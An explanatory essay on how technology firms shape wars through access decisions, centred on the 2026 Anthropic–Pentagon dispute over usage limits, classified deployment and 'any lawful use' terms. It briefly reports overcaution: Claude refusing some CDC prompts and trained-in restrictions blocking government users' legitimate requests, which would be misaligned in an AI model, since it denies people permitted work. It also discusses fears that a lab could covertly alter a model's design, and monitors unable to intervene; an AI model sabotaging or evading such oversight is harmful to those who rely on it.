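# When technology companies choose sides in war, and what this means for AI companies

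## How a company can affect who wins a war

Modern armed forces rely on satellites, cloud computing and artificial intelligence that private companies own and operate. These companies decide who may use their systems, where, for what purpose and for how long. A decision to give, limit, delay or withdraw a customer's use of a technology is an *access decision*. An access decision that helps or hinders a *belligerent*, a party fighting in an armed conflict, affects the war whether or not the company meant to take a side.

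Executives often deny that they mean to affect who wins a war. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, wrote that Microsoft is a company and not a country when he described its help to Ukraine against Russian cyberattacks (quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *How companies go to war*). He made the same point to employees in September 2025, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, when he explained why Microsoft had disabled services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He also asserted the power that is in dispute, saying that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

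A company can remain involved in a war even if it treats both sides alike. DJI, the Chinese maker of consumer drones, suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. Both armies kept flying its drones, some with altered software that broadcasts a false location.

A company can also be drawn into a war before it has decided anything. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled modems on a network belonging to Viasat, an American satellite internet firm whose customers included Ukraine's military. *A Parallel Terrain*, a study by the Atlantic Council think tank's DFRLab, reports that the attack also knocked nearly 6,000 German wind turbines offline and hit modems in French ambulances and fire engines. Any firm that supplies one side in a war risks becoming a target, and its civilian customers share that risk.

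### Supplying, refusing, limiting, pricing, designing

The most straightforward way for a company to help is to supply what a country needs. On the day Russia invaded, Ukrainian officials and Amazon's cloud business listed the state's most essential records, including the population registry, land titles and tax records. Two days later, the first suitcase-sized storage units arrived through Poland. By December 2022, Ukraine had moved more than 10 petabytes of data to cloud data centres in NATO countries. Political scientist Tobias Liebetrau argues that this indirectly extended NATO's deterrence to Ukraine's records, according to the University of Copenhagen's summary of his research, *Digital infrastructure reshapes the logic of war* (2025).

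A company can also refuse access to its products. Planet Labs, a Californian satellite imaging firm, told customers in April 2026 that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region. The US government had asked all imagery providers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. A government can prompt such a decision, but the decision is still the company's as long as the government has only asked.

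Limits by place or purpose are harder to notice, because the customer keeps most of the service. In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused to extend its Starlink satellite internet to Sevastopol for a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. According to DW's *Ukraine* (2023), he said the company had never activated Starlink there and so had switched nothing off. Microsoft limited the Israeli unit's service by purpose. When Microsoft (2025) opened its formal review, it cited its standard terms, under which customers may not use its cloud to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians.

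A company can have much the same effect through price and timing. Delivering Starlink terminals to Ukraine had cost SpaceX $80 million by October 2022, according to Scientific American's *How Technology Companies Are Shaping the Ukraine Conflict*, and a subsidised service ends when the company stops paying, unless someone else takes over the bill. Planet Labs had first delayed the release of its Iran images by 14 days. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* describes the delay as an attempt to keep the images from "adversarial actors" while preserving some transparency. A two-week-old picture still helps a journalist document a strike, but it is of little use for finding a mobile missile launcher.

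Finally, a company affects a war through design, by deciding in advance what its product will do. Google turned off live traffic data in Ukraine for every user, but the change benefited Ukraine's army, because Russia could have used the data to locate Ukrainian forces. Design has a much broader effect in AI, because training shapes how a model responds even to requests its developers never considered individually. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some of the agency's prompts because it was built for the general public. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

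### Three routes from an AI lab to an army

*AI labs* such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A military customer can use such a model through a public service, a government cloud or an isolated classified network. The lab has the most control in the first case and the least in the last. The best public evidence concerns Anthropic, because the technical arrangements came up in its 2026 lawsuits against the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

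The lab can shape nearly everything on the public service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection on commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect activity it considers harmful and can sometimes intervene in real time, and has a *usage policy*, a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses of the product. A lab that provides its own service can also replace the model or close an account.

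In a government cloud, a hosting company runs the model in an environment that officials have approved for government data. Claude received this approval in June 2025, at the highest certification levels for unclassified and controlled unclassified work. The lab builds the model and negotiates the terms, but it generally needs the host's cooperation to learn how a customer uses the model or to end that customer's access.

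A company loses most of its remaining control over a model when the model runs on an isolated classified network. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers using their feedback. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it has no further technical role and cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the tool cannot intervene. The usage policy remains a promise that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Under these conditions, the Pentagon demanded an *any-lawful-use term*, which lets a government customer use a product for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

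One way a lab can keep control over a model after delivering it is through what it has already trained into the model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and the California court saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one. A federal appeals court in Washington took the government's worry more seriously. In September 2026 it upheld a *supply chain risk designation* against the company, which is a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which was listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States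 Department of War*).

A company can also withhold its next model. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude like ordinary software; it has to train a new model to replace the old one. A lab that withholds the successor leaves its customer with a product that falls behind within months. This gives the lab leverage in a contract negotiation, but it does not help stop an operation already under way. The maker of an *open-weight model* publishes the model's parameters and gives up even this leverage over the published version, since anyone with enough hardware can run it and the maker cannot switch it off.

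### What differs from an ordinary arms maker

A company that provides an ongoing service can usually affect a war faster than one that sells weapons, because it can cut the service off. On 5 February 2026, SpaceX moved to a *whitelist* of approved Starlink terminals and disconnected those not registered in Ukraine. Russian units fell back mainly on traditional communications for several days, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW. An arms maker can't control how shells are used once it has sold them. It can withhold spare parts and software updates for other weapons, but this usually takes time to have an effect. An AI lab's power over a war depends heavily on how its customer gets the model. The lab has relatively little control over a frontier model on a classified network, but it can more easily cut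 off access to the same model on a public service.

The same product also serves civilians. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, observe that armies once defined a problem and invited bids to solve it, but technology companies now increasingly explain the ideal battlefield to them. A company that sells mainly to civilians can more easily walk away from military work. Google could give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, without endangering its main business, which would be much harder for a firm that depends on defence orders. Civilian sales also weaken the state's usual checks, because governments commonly license arms exports sale by sale, but anyone can order a DJI drone online for a few thousand dollars. A cut-off aimed at soldiers can also disrupt service for everyone else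 on the network. SpaceX's whitelist did Ukraine little harm because the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time.

Some of the services a state needs in wartime have one obvious supplier. Bienvenue and colleagues count at least eighteen American technology companies directly supporting Ukraine's war effort or its civilian needs by February 2024, but these companies do different jobs. SpaceX owns about half of the roughly 10,000 satellites in orbit, by Engelsberg Ideas' estimate. A supplier with customers in many states can also have interests that conflict with those of one of them. Musk's car company, Tesla, depends heavily on the Chinese market, and a Taiwanese analyst has asked what would happen to Taiwan's Starlink service if China used that market to put pressure on him. In October 2023 Taiwan's president pledged $1.3 billion for a satellite network under Taiwanese control.

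Frontier AI looks less concentrated than satellite networks, or at least its monopolies have been shorter. A lab with a comparable model can replace a rival far faster than a company can launch thousands of satellites. Built In notes that Anthropic was for a long time the only AI company whose services US defence and intelligence agencies could use for classified work. AM 920 The Answer's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that OpenAI made a deal to supply the military after the Pentagon cancelled its $200 million contract with Anthropic.

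### The main decisions, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Company | Choice | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Declined to renew its Project Maven contract | Rival contractors |
| February 2022 | SpaceX | Activated Starlink in Ukraine | Ukraine |
| April 2022 | DJI | Suspended business in Russia and Ukraine | Neither side clearly |
| September 2022 | SpaceX | Refused to extend Starlink to Sevastopol | Russia |
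| September 2025 | Microsoft | Disabled services to an Israeli defence ministry unit | Palestinians under surveillance, if anyone |
| February 2026 | SpaceX | Cut off Starlink terminals not registered in Ukraine | Ukraine |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Refused the Pentagon's any-lawful-use term | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Planet Labs | Withheld images of Iran and the region | The United States and Israel |
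| April 2026 | Anthropic | Released its Mythos model to selected users for cyber defence | The users it selected, later including US agencies |

The size of some of these gains is a matter of judgement. Ukraine might have failed to sink the fleet at Sevastopol even with a connection, and a unit that loses one cloud provider can look for another.

### Five views, and where they part

People who have argued over these cases hold roughly five views about who should decide.

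1. Governments decide how their armed forces use a technology, and companies supply it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department.
2. A company may work with the military and still refuse certain uses, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did when he wrote that it "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.
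3. Companies should arm democracies and deny their best technology to the rivals of democracies.
4. Companies should stay neutral between belligerents, or stay out of war altogether.
5. No single company should be able to make such a decision, however good its judgement, because a state that depends on one supplier has lost part of its sovereignty.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a company's choice changes the fighting at all. Four days after the Starlink cut-off, a Ukrainian defence adviser reported that Russia had begun mass deliveries of substitute terminals to the front. If substitutes usually arrive that fast and work well, companies' power over wars is less alarming than it looks, and refusing to supply a military achieves less than supporters of refusal hope.

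A second question is whether a company can see and limit what a military customer does. If it can't, a lab that permits some uses and forbids others has to trust the customer to comply. It also matters whether a government can force a company to cooperate or punish it for refusing. In the same meeting, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence.

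The plan to arm democracies and deny their rivals also raises the question of whether the lab or its home government decides which countries get the strongest AI models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company, but this leaves open who would have prevailed if they had disagreed. All five views also need some account of whom the companies answer to, whether shareholders, employees, courts, voters at home, or the people in other countries who live with the results.

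## The view that governments decide and companies supply

In this view, a company that sells technology to an armed force should leave decisions about its use to the government, provided the government obeys the law. The Pentagon takes this position on AI. According to Semafor, officials think a lab should have no more say over how the Pentagon uses its model than other suppliers have over the weapons they sell.

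### Accountability, planning and dependence

The case for this view begins with accountability for war. Voters can punish elected leaders for starting a war or fighting it badly, but they can't punish the head of an AI lab in the same way. Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made this argument during the dispute with Anthropic. He told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* quotes his objection to letting any one company add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

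Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, applies the argument to customers as well as uses. Angelo (2026) reports in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* that Luckey thinks anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond what the law requires in choosing its customers wants a "corporatocracy". He lets the US government decide whom he can sell to, whoever is president. Anduril's business is selling to the military, so this rule is much easier for him to accept than it would be for a lab with mostly civilian customers. This is a reason to check his argument, but not to dismiss it.

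A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the equipment will work. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey said that if every supplier had its own rules, the Pentagon would face a "patchwork" and would have to check each plan against the limits of, say, five companies. Michael says he tried to negotiate such rules and gave up. According to SecurityWeek, he put scenarios to Anthropic over three months, including a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and Anthropic offered an exception for each. He decided that exceptions couldn't work because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. He told reporters, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI*, that the military would have 90 seconds to shoot down such a hypersonic missile, which leaves no time to consult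 a supplier.

Michael's worry grew after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the Maduro raid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael's memorandum on the episode, where he described "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that she saw no reason for anger if the company had only asked a question. She thought a supplier of a new technology that "fails in unpredictable ways" has good reason to ask what the military is doing with it.

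The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank that filed a brief supporting the government in Anthropic's appeal, makes the argument about dependence. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On this argument, a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend to sabotage anything. His colleague Leigh Ann O'Neill objects to companies that market themselves as indispensable and then claim a right to decide when the country may use their products in its defence. She says in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (2026) that operational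 control "can't rest with a private permission structure".

Some evidence supports the planning argument. The federal appeals court in Washington noted that restrictions Anthropic trained into Claude have more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. But the Pentagon kept using Claude during the US war on Iran, after it had broken with the company, and Axios reported in March that this use did not violate Anthropic's terms. Commanders could evidently plan around two known limits for a while. Michael would presumably reply that the next operation might be different, and nobody can rule that out. His argument is stronger against a supplier that reinterprets its terms during an operation than against one that states its limits before anyone signs.

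### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth turned this view into a purchasing rule before the dispute with Anthropic became public. In a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders, the Department of War (2026) committed itself to AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth ordered the under secretary responsible for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July.

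Under the any-lawful-use term, the customer no longer has to ask for exceptions, and the lab cannot object to a lawful use merely because it thinks the use is unwise. The term does not by itself oblige a company to sign a contract. It also does not specify who decides whether a use is lawful, although in a classified operation the government's own lawyers will decide first.

Other parts of the memorandum weaken the comparison between a model and an ordinary weapon. Hegseth wanted the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. A military that wants every new model within a month depends on its suppliers' continuing cooperation far more than one that buys a stock of shells. Hegseth also told programme managers to build systems from replaceable parts, so that the Pentagon could swap one supplier's component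 for another's at commercial speed. This remedy for dependence does not require anyone to give up a usage policy.

He also wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not reliably do what its makers and users intend. An elected government may make that trade, but the any-lawful-use term arrived together with an order to speed up testing and certification.

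### What the other labs accepted

Elon Musk's xAI agreed to the Pentagon's standard for classified systems in February 2026, a defence official confirmed to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). OpenAI reached its agreement days later, just after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, and Google followed in April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, they will provide their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

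OpenAI published part of its contract, so its terms are the easiest to check. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But the contract permits use "for all lawful purposes", and some of the limits that follow are much stronger than others.

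The clause on weapons adds little to the any-lawful-use term. It bars the Pentagon from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control in a particular case, the clause doesn't either. Fortune (2026) quoted Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, as saying that the revised contract "does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to".

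OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. After criticism, it negotiated extra wording, published on 2 March, that prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Bullock called the new surveillance wording a significant improvement. However, the prohibition covers only intentional surveillance, and it begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which leaves some room for legal interpretation.

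OpenAI relies at least as much on how it delivers the model. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, which it may update at its discretion, and has security-cleared staff working alongside the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had cited Anthropic's ability to alter a model's guardrails as a reason to exclude it, yet OpenAI says it keeps full control over its own models' guardrails. If a supplier's power to change its software makes planning impossible, then OpenAI's contract has the same defect. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI has accepted the principle of lawful use and so is less likely to use that power against it, but its objection to Anthropic would then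 be about trust rather than control.

Google accepted weaker limits, judging by the reported text. According to The Next Web, the contract says the system "is not intended" and "should not be used" for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. Bullock told reporters that this wording states a wish and has no legal force, so a customer who ignores it has not breached the contract. The agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", according to The Decoder. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. A spokesperson said Google remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without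 appropriate human oversight. Google's principles may well be the same as OpenAI's, but it has kept fewer means of enforcing them.

The terms that the remaining companies accepted are unclear. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the general standard. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic (Warren, 2026). One of the eight, Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model.

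Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds that governments should decide, but he makes an exception for mass surveillance. He told employees that they might think the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela operation bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*. In the same week, he promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it violates the Constitution, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). If Congress did legalize it, OpenAI would be overruling Congress on a constitutional question, which Michael says no company should do.

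### From accountability to a duty to sell

Elected leaders are accountable for a war, but that does not mean a particular company must help them fight it. A government is also accountable for its roads, yet a builder may turn down a contract to build them. AFPI accepts this, since Thayer says a company may decline the government's business. Michael's public argument was also limited to companies that want to make money from the Pentagon, which he said should tune their guardrails to its lawful uses. Even Google, which accepted the any-lawful-use term, had quietly dropped out of a Pentagon drone swarm contest, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web.

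Luckey goes further by treating a company's choice of customers as a matter of foreign policy. But a law that permits a sale doesn't require it, and if Congress has left companies free to refuse, a company that refuses is using a freedom that elected legislators gave it. Luckey would need to show that Congress should take this freedom away, and a democratic argument for that would have to leave the decision to Congress. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warns instead that if Silicon Valley takes away white-collar jobs and refuses to help the military, the result will be nationalisation (Fortune, 2026). He may be right about what governments will do, but his prediction doesn't establish what companies owe them.

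A company that sells on conditions is a harder case for this view. Its supporters call such conditions a veto, but accountable officials agreed to Anthropic's original restrictions when they bought Claude. Those officials could have refused, and signing contracts is one of the ordinary ways a government makes decisions. Supporters reply that officials had little choice while Claude was the only model on classified networks, and that terms accepted for office work may bind a commander who never saw them. This reply has some merit, but one company's conditions amount to less of a veto when the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers, and by May it had eight.

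### When the law has little to say

The any-lawful-use term protects people only as well as the law does. Warren points out that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule, Pentagon directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Google's contract has similar wording, and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, noted that appropriate oversight doesn't have to mean that a person intervenes between the choice of a target and the order to fire. On surveillance, Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. AI makes such data far more useful because a model can sift records that no team of analysts would have time to read.

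The executive can also change some of the rules itself. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, and in the January memorandum Hegseth set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. He did not mention the directive, but it is one of those requirements. The Brennan Center adds that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of civilian harm. A promise to act lawfully is a weaker safeguard than it sounds if a department writes a rule, interprets it in secret and can waive it.

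OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can do this. The published wording gives reason to doubt that OpenAI's does. The sentence that cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, is about testing. The sentence on human control refers to law, regulation and department policy without a date, so the Pentagon could read it as meaning whatever policy is in force at the time.

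Michael responds to the whole objection by saying that the country already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that the Pentagon has had rules on autonomy for years. If they are inadequate, he says, Congress and the agencies should improve them. Thayer also sees a role for judges, and agreed with the California court that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review. These are good answers about who should fix the law, but they leave open what should happen in the meantime, and in April Axios found Congress far from passing limits on military AI. A court can help only if somebody learns of a classified use and can challenge it.

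Domestic surveillance poses a particular problem for the accountability argument, which depends on voters, journalists and opposition politicians being free to hold a government to account. A government that monitors them on a large scale weakens the check that is supposed to justify leaving the decision to it. Autonomous weapons used abroad do not threaten domestic accountability as directly, so someone could consistently defer to the government on weapons but refuse to support surveillance.

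### Other governments

An autocrat's generals also need equipment that works when they expect it to. The planning argument therefore applies to every armed force, so it can't show that a company ought to supply any of them. Only the accountability argument could show that, and it fails where voters can't remove their leaders. Luckey's appeal to the "democratic experiment" doesn't justify a Chinese firm supplying the People's Liberation Army on Beijing's orders.

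This view is harder to apply when the customer is a foreign democracy, because both that country's government and the company's own have a claim to decide. Israel's government answers to Israeli voters, and on the simplest version of the view Microsoft should have let the Israeli defence ministry use its cloud for any purpose that Israeli law allowed. But the Palestinians whose calls the ministry's unit was suspected of storing had no vote in Israel's elections. Luckey leaves the choice between foreign governments to Washington and sells where the United States permits. This gives American companies a clear rule, but their foreign customers then depend on the American government instead of an American executive, and Ukrainian or Taiwanese voters can remove neither.

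## The view that a company may refuse certain military uses

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) made Anthropic's case for refusing some military uses. He argued that a company may leave a few uses out of what it sells, because it knows where its model is unreliable and because the law has not kept up with some uses. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology case by case. He also accepted that the department may pick another supplier, and offered to help it switch.

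A company can hold this view without being pacifist. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### Two refusals and their reasons

The first refusal concerns lethal autonomous warfare. According to the federal appeals court in Washington, this could involve Claude independently identifying an object as a military target, determining that the conditions for attacking it are satisfied and launching the strike. Amodei objects because today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough". A language model can respond in ways its developers did not intend, and this is more dangerous when it acts with little human supervision. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research, but says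 it did not accept. He doesn't object to such weapons in principle. He calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. His refusal should therefore end once the models are reliable enough, although he named no test for this.

Amodei worries about mass surveillance of Americans mainly because AI would make it far more effective. The government can already buy records about Americans without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. Amodei argues that where this is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. Better models would make the problem worse, so Anthropic would have no reason to drop its refusal as the technology improves. He supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so the limit protects only Americans.

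His emails to Emil Michael at the Pentagon focused more on the technology. He argued that Claude was not safe for either use, and Anthropic feared that, if used for surveillance, it might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". On 15 January he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. But Anthropic also told the California court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and in an essay that January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

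Both explanations can be sincere, but the difference matters to a customer because a technical limit should lapse when the technology improves, while one based on values may be permanent. The Pentagon had some reason to wonder which kind it was getting.

### Four grounds for refusing

Fifteen individuals and groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the Washington appeal, and only AFPI's Joel Thayer filed for the government. But Anthropic's supporters rely on at least four different grounds, which justify quite different refusals.

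**Product safety.** A company may refuse to sell a product for a use in which it is likely to fail dangerously. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief in April supporting Anthropic partly for this reason. Their technical opinion carries some weight because they work for Anthropic's competitors and filed in a personal capacity. MLex's summary of the brief, *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'* (2026), says they call the technical concerns behind Anthropic's limits legitimate and the risks "profound".

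Product safety can justify a company's refusal of a lawful use, but only until the fault in the product is fixed. It can't justify refusing to support a war the company thinks is wrong, or refusing surveillance that works as intended. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*, reported that the employees had a further argument for those limits, which was that developers' own restrictions are a safeguard where there is no public law.

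**Moral complicity.** Someone who knowingly supplies the means for a wrong shares responsibility for it. Fourteen scholars, the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), apply this principle to autonomous weapons. They argue that in a just war, a human must judge whether the force is proportionate to the military goal and whether noncombatants are protected. They consider this practical judgement and "not mere pattern matching", so they think an autonomous weapon could never meet these conditions, however accurate. They acknowledge that this goes further than Anthropic's position.

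The Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, uses the same idea against Anthropic. In a brief with other human rights organisations, it argues that the Pentagon has used Claude for war crimes and that this puts the company and its officers at risk of prosecution. If that is right, Anthropic would have to refuse much more than two uses to avoid complicity. But avoiding complicity only gives a company a reason not to take part in a wrong. It doesn't entitle the company to stop the military from using someone else's model, and companies with different values will refuse different things.

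**Freedom of contract.** Sellers may set terms that buyers are free to reject. TechNet and three other technology trade associations rely mainly on this argument in their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They object that the Pentagon turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a national security finding without following the procedures Congress set. They warn that technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. Their argument applies whether or not Anthropic's limits are wise. CCIA, one of the four associations, renewed the complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), after Anthropic lost the appeal.

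Former military leaders also concentrated on the punishment. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Former Secretaries, Generals, and U.S. Military Officials seek to file amici brief* (2026) reports that former service secretaries, generals and other officials asked to file a brief supporting a court order against the designation. In a separate open letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*, signatories including former CIA director Michael Hayden and retired vice admiral Donald Arthur argue that such designations exist to protect the country from "infiltration by foreign adversaries". The signatories also treat concern about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as mainstream, but a person could sign the letter and still think Anthropic should have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

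Freedom of contract justifies almost any refusal made before signing, and it gives the customer the same freedom to leave. The two courts agreed on this. The appeals court's majority wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026) and held that free speech law did not oblige the Pentagon to continue the relationship. The California judge, who ruled largely for Anthropic, also thought the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The courts disagreed about what else the government may do to a company that refuses. Freedom of contract can't show that a refusal is right, and it doesn't excuse breaking a signed contract.

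**Protecting citizens from their own state.** The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which campaign for privacy and free expression, argue that "lawful" is too weak a limit on surveillance. Their brief, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), does not address autonomous weapons, but it has the most detailed evidence on surveillance. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had bought location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. A 1986 law requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for some data held by communications providers, but it does not cover data brokers.

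The government has also stretched the laws that do apply. One statute let it demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials secretly interpreted "relevant" to cover records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States, and the National Security Agency collected them for nearly a decade. The ACLU and CDT add that people rarely learn they have been watched, and when they sue, the government argues that they can't prove they were watched or that the case would expose state secrets.

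Under this argument, a company may refuse a lawful request even if its product works well, because the law itself is inadequate. The argument is weaker once Congress has openly debated and approved a practice, since nobody can then say that the law has merely failed to keep up. It also gives a company no reason to refuse the use of its product in a strike abroad.

The ACLU and CDT also question where Anthropic drew its line. Press reports suggest that the company did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. One programme under that law has nearly 300,000 foreign targets and also collects, without a warrant, the messages of Americans who are in contact with them. A company that aimed to protect citizens from their own state would have good reason to count this as mass surveillance.

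### When a limit becomes a veto

Thayer's charge of a private veto fits some limits much better than others. It is fair if the military must get the supplier's consent during an operation, and Michael says Anthropic wanted that.

In a court declaration, Michael described a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic created a problem by trying to be flexible, because its executives would have to rule on requests for exceptions in the middle of a battle. An absolute ban would leave them nothing to decide. Exceptions written into the contract would also avoid the call, but Michael had already rejected those.

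Vague wording can have the same effect, because someone has to decide what it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using its models to incite violence or develop weapons, yet Claude reportedly helped in the Maduro raid. The appeals court treated the Anthropic executive's question to a contractor as part of a dispute over whether the contract barred such a use, a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

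The California court found this less convincing. The record did not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or morality, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that he had no objection. The court's reading seems better. Still, a supplier that reserves the right to interpret its terms during an operation has something close to a veto, even if it never uses it. A contract could solve this by letting the customer interpret the limits during the operation and settling any dispute afterwards. This is roughly how classified networks already work, since Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon does with Claude there.

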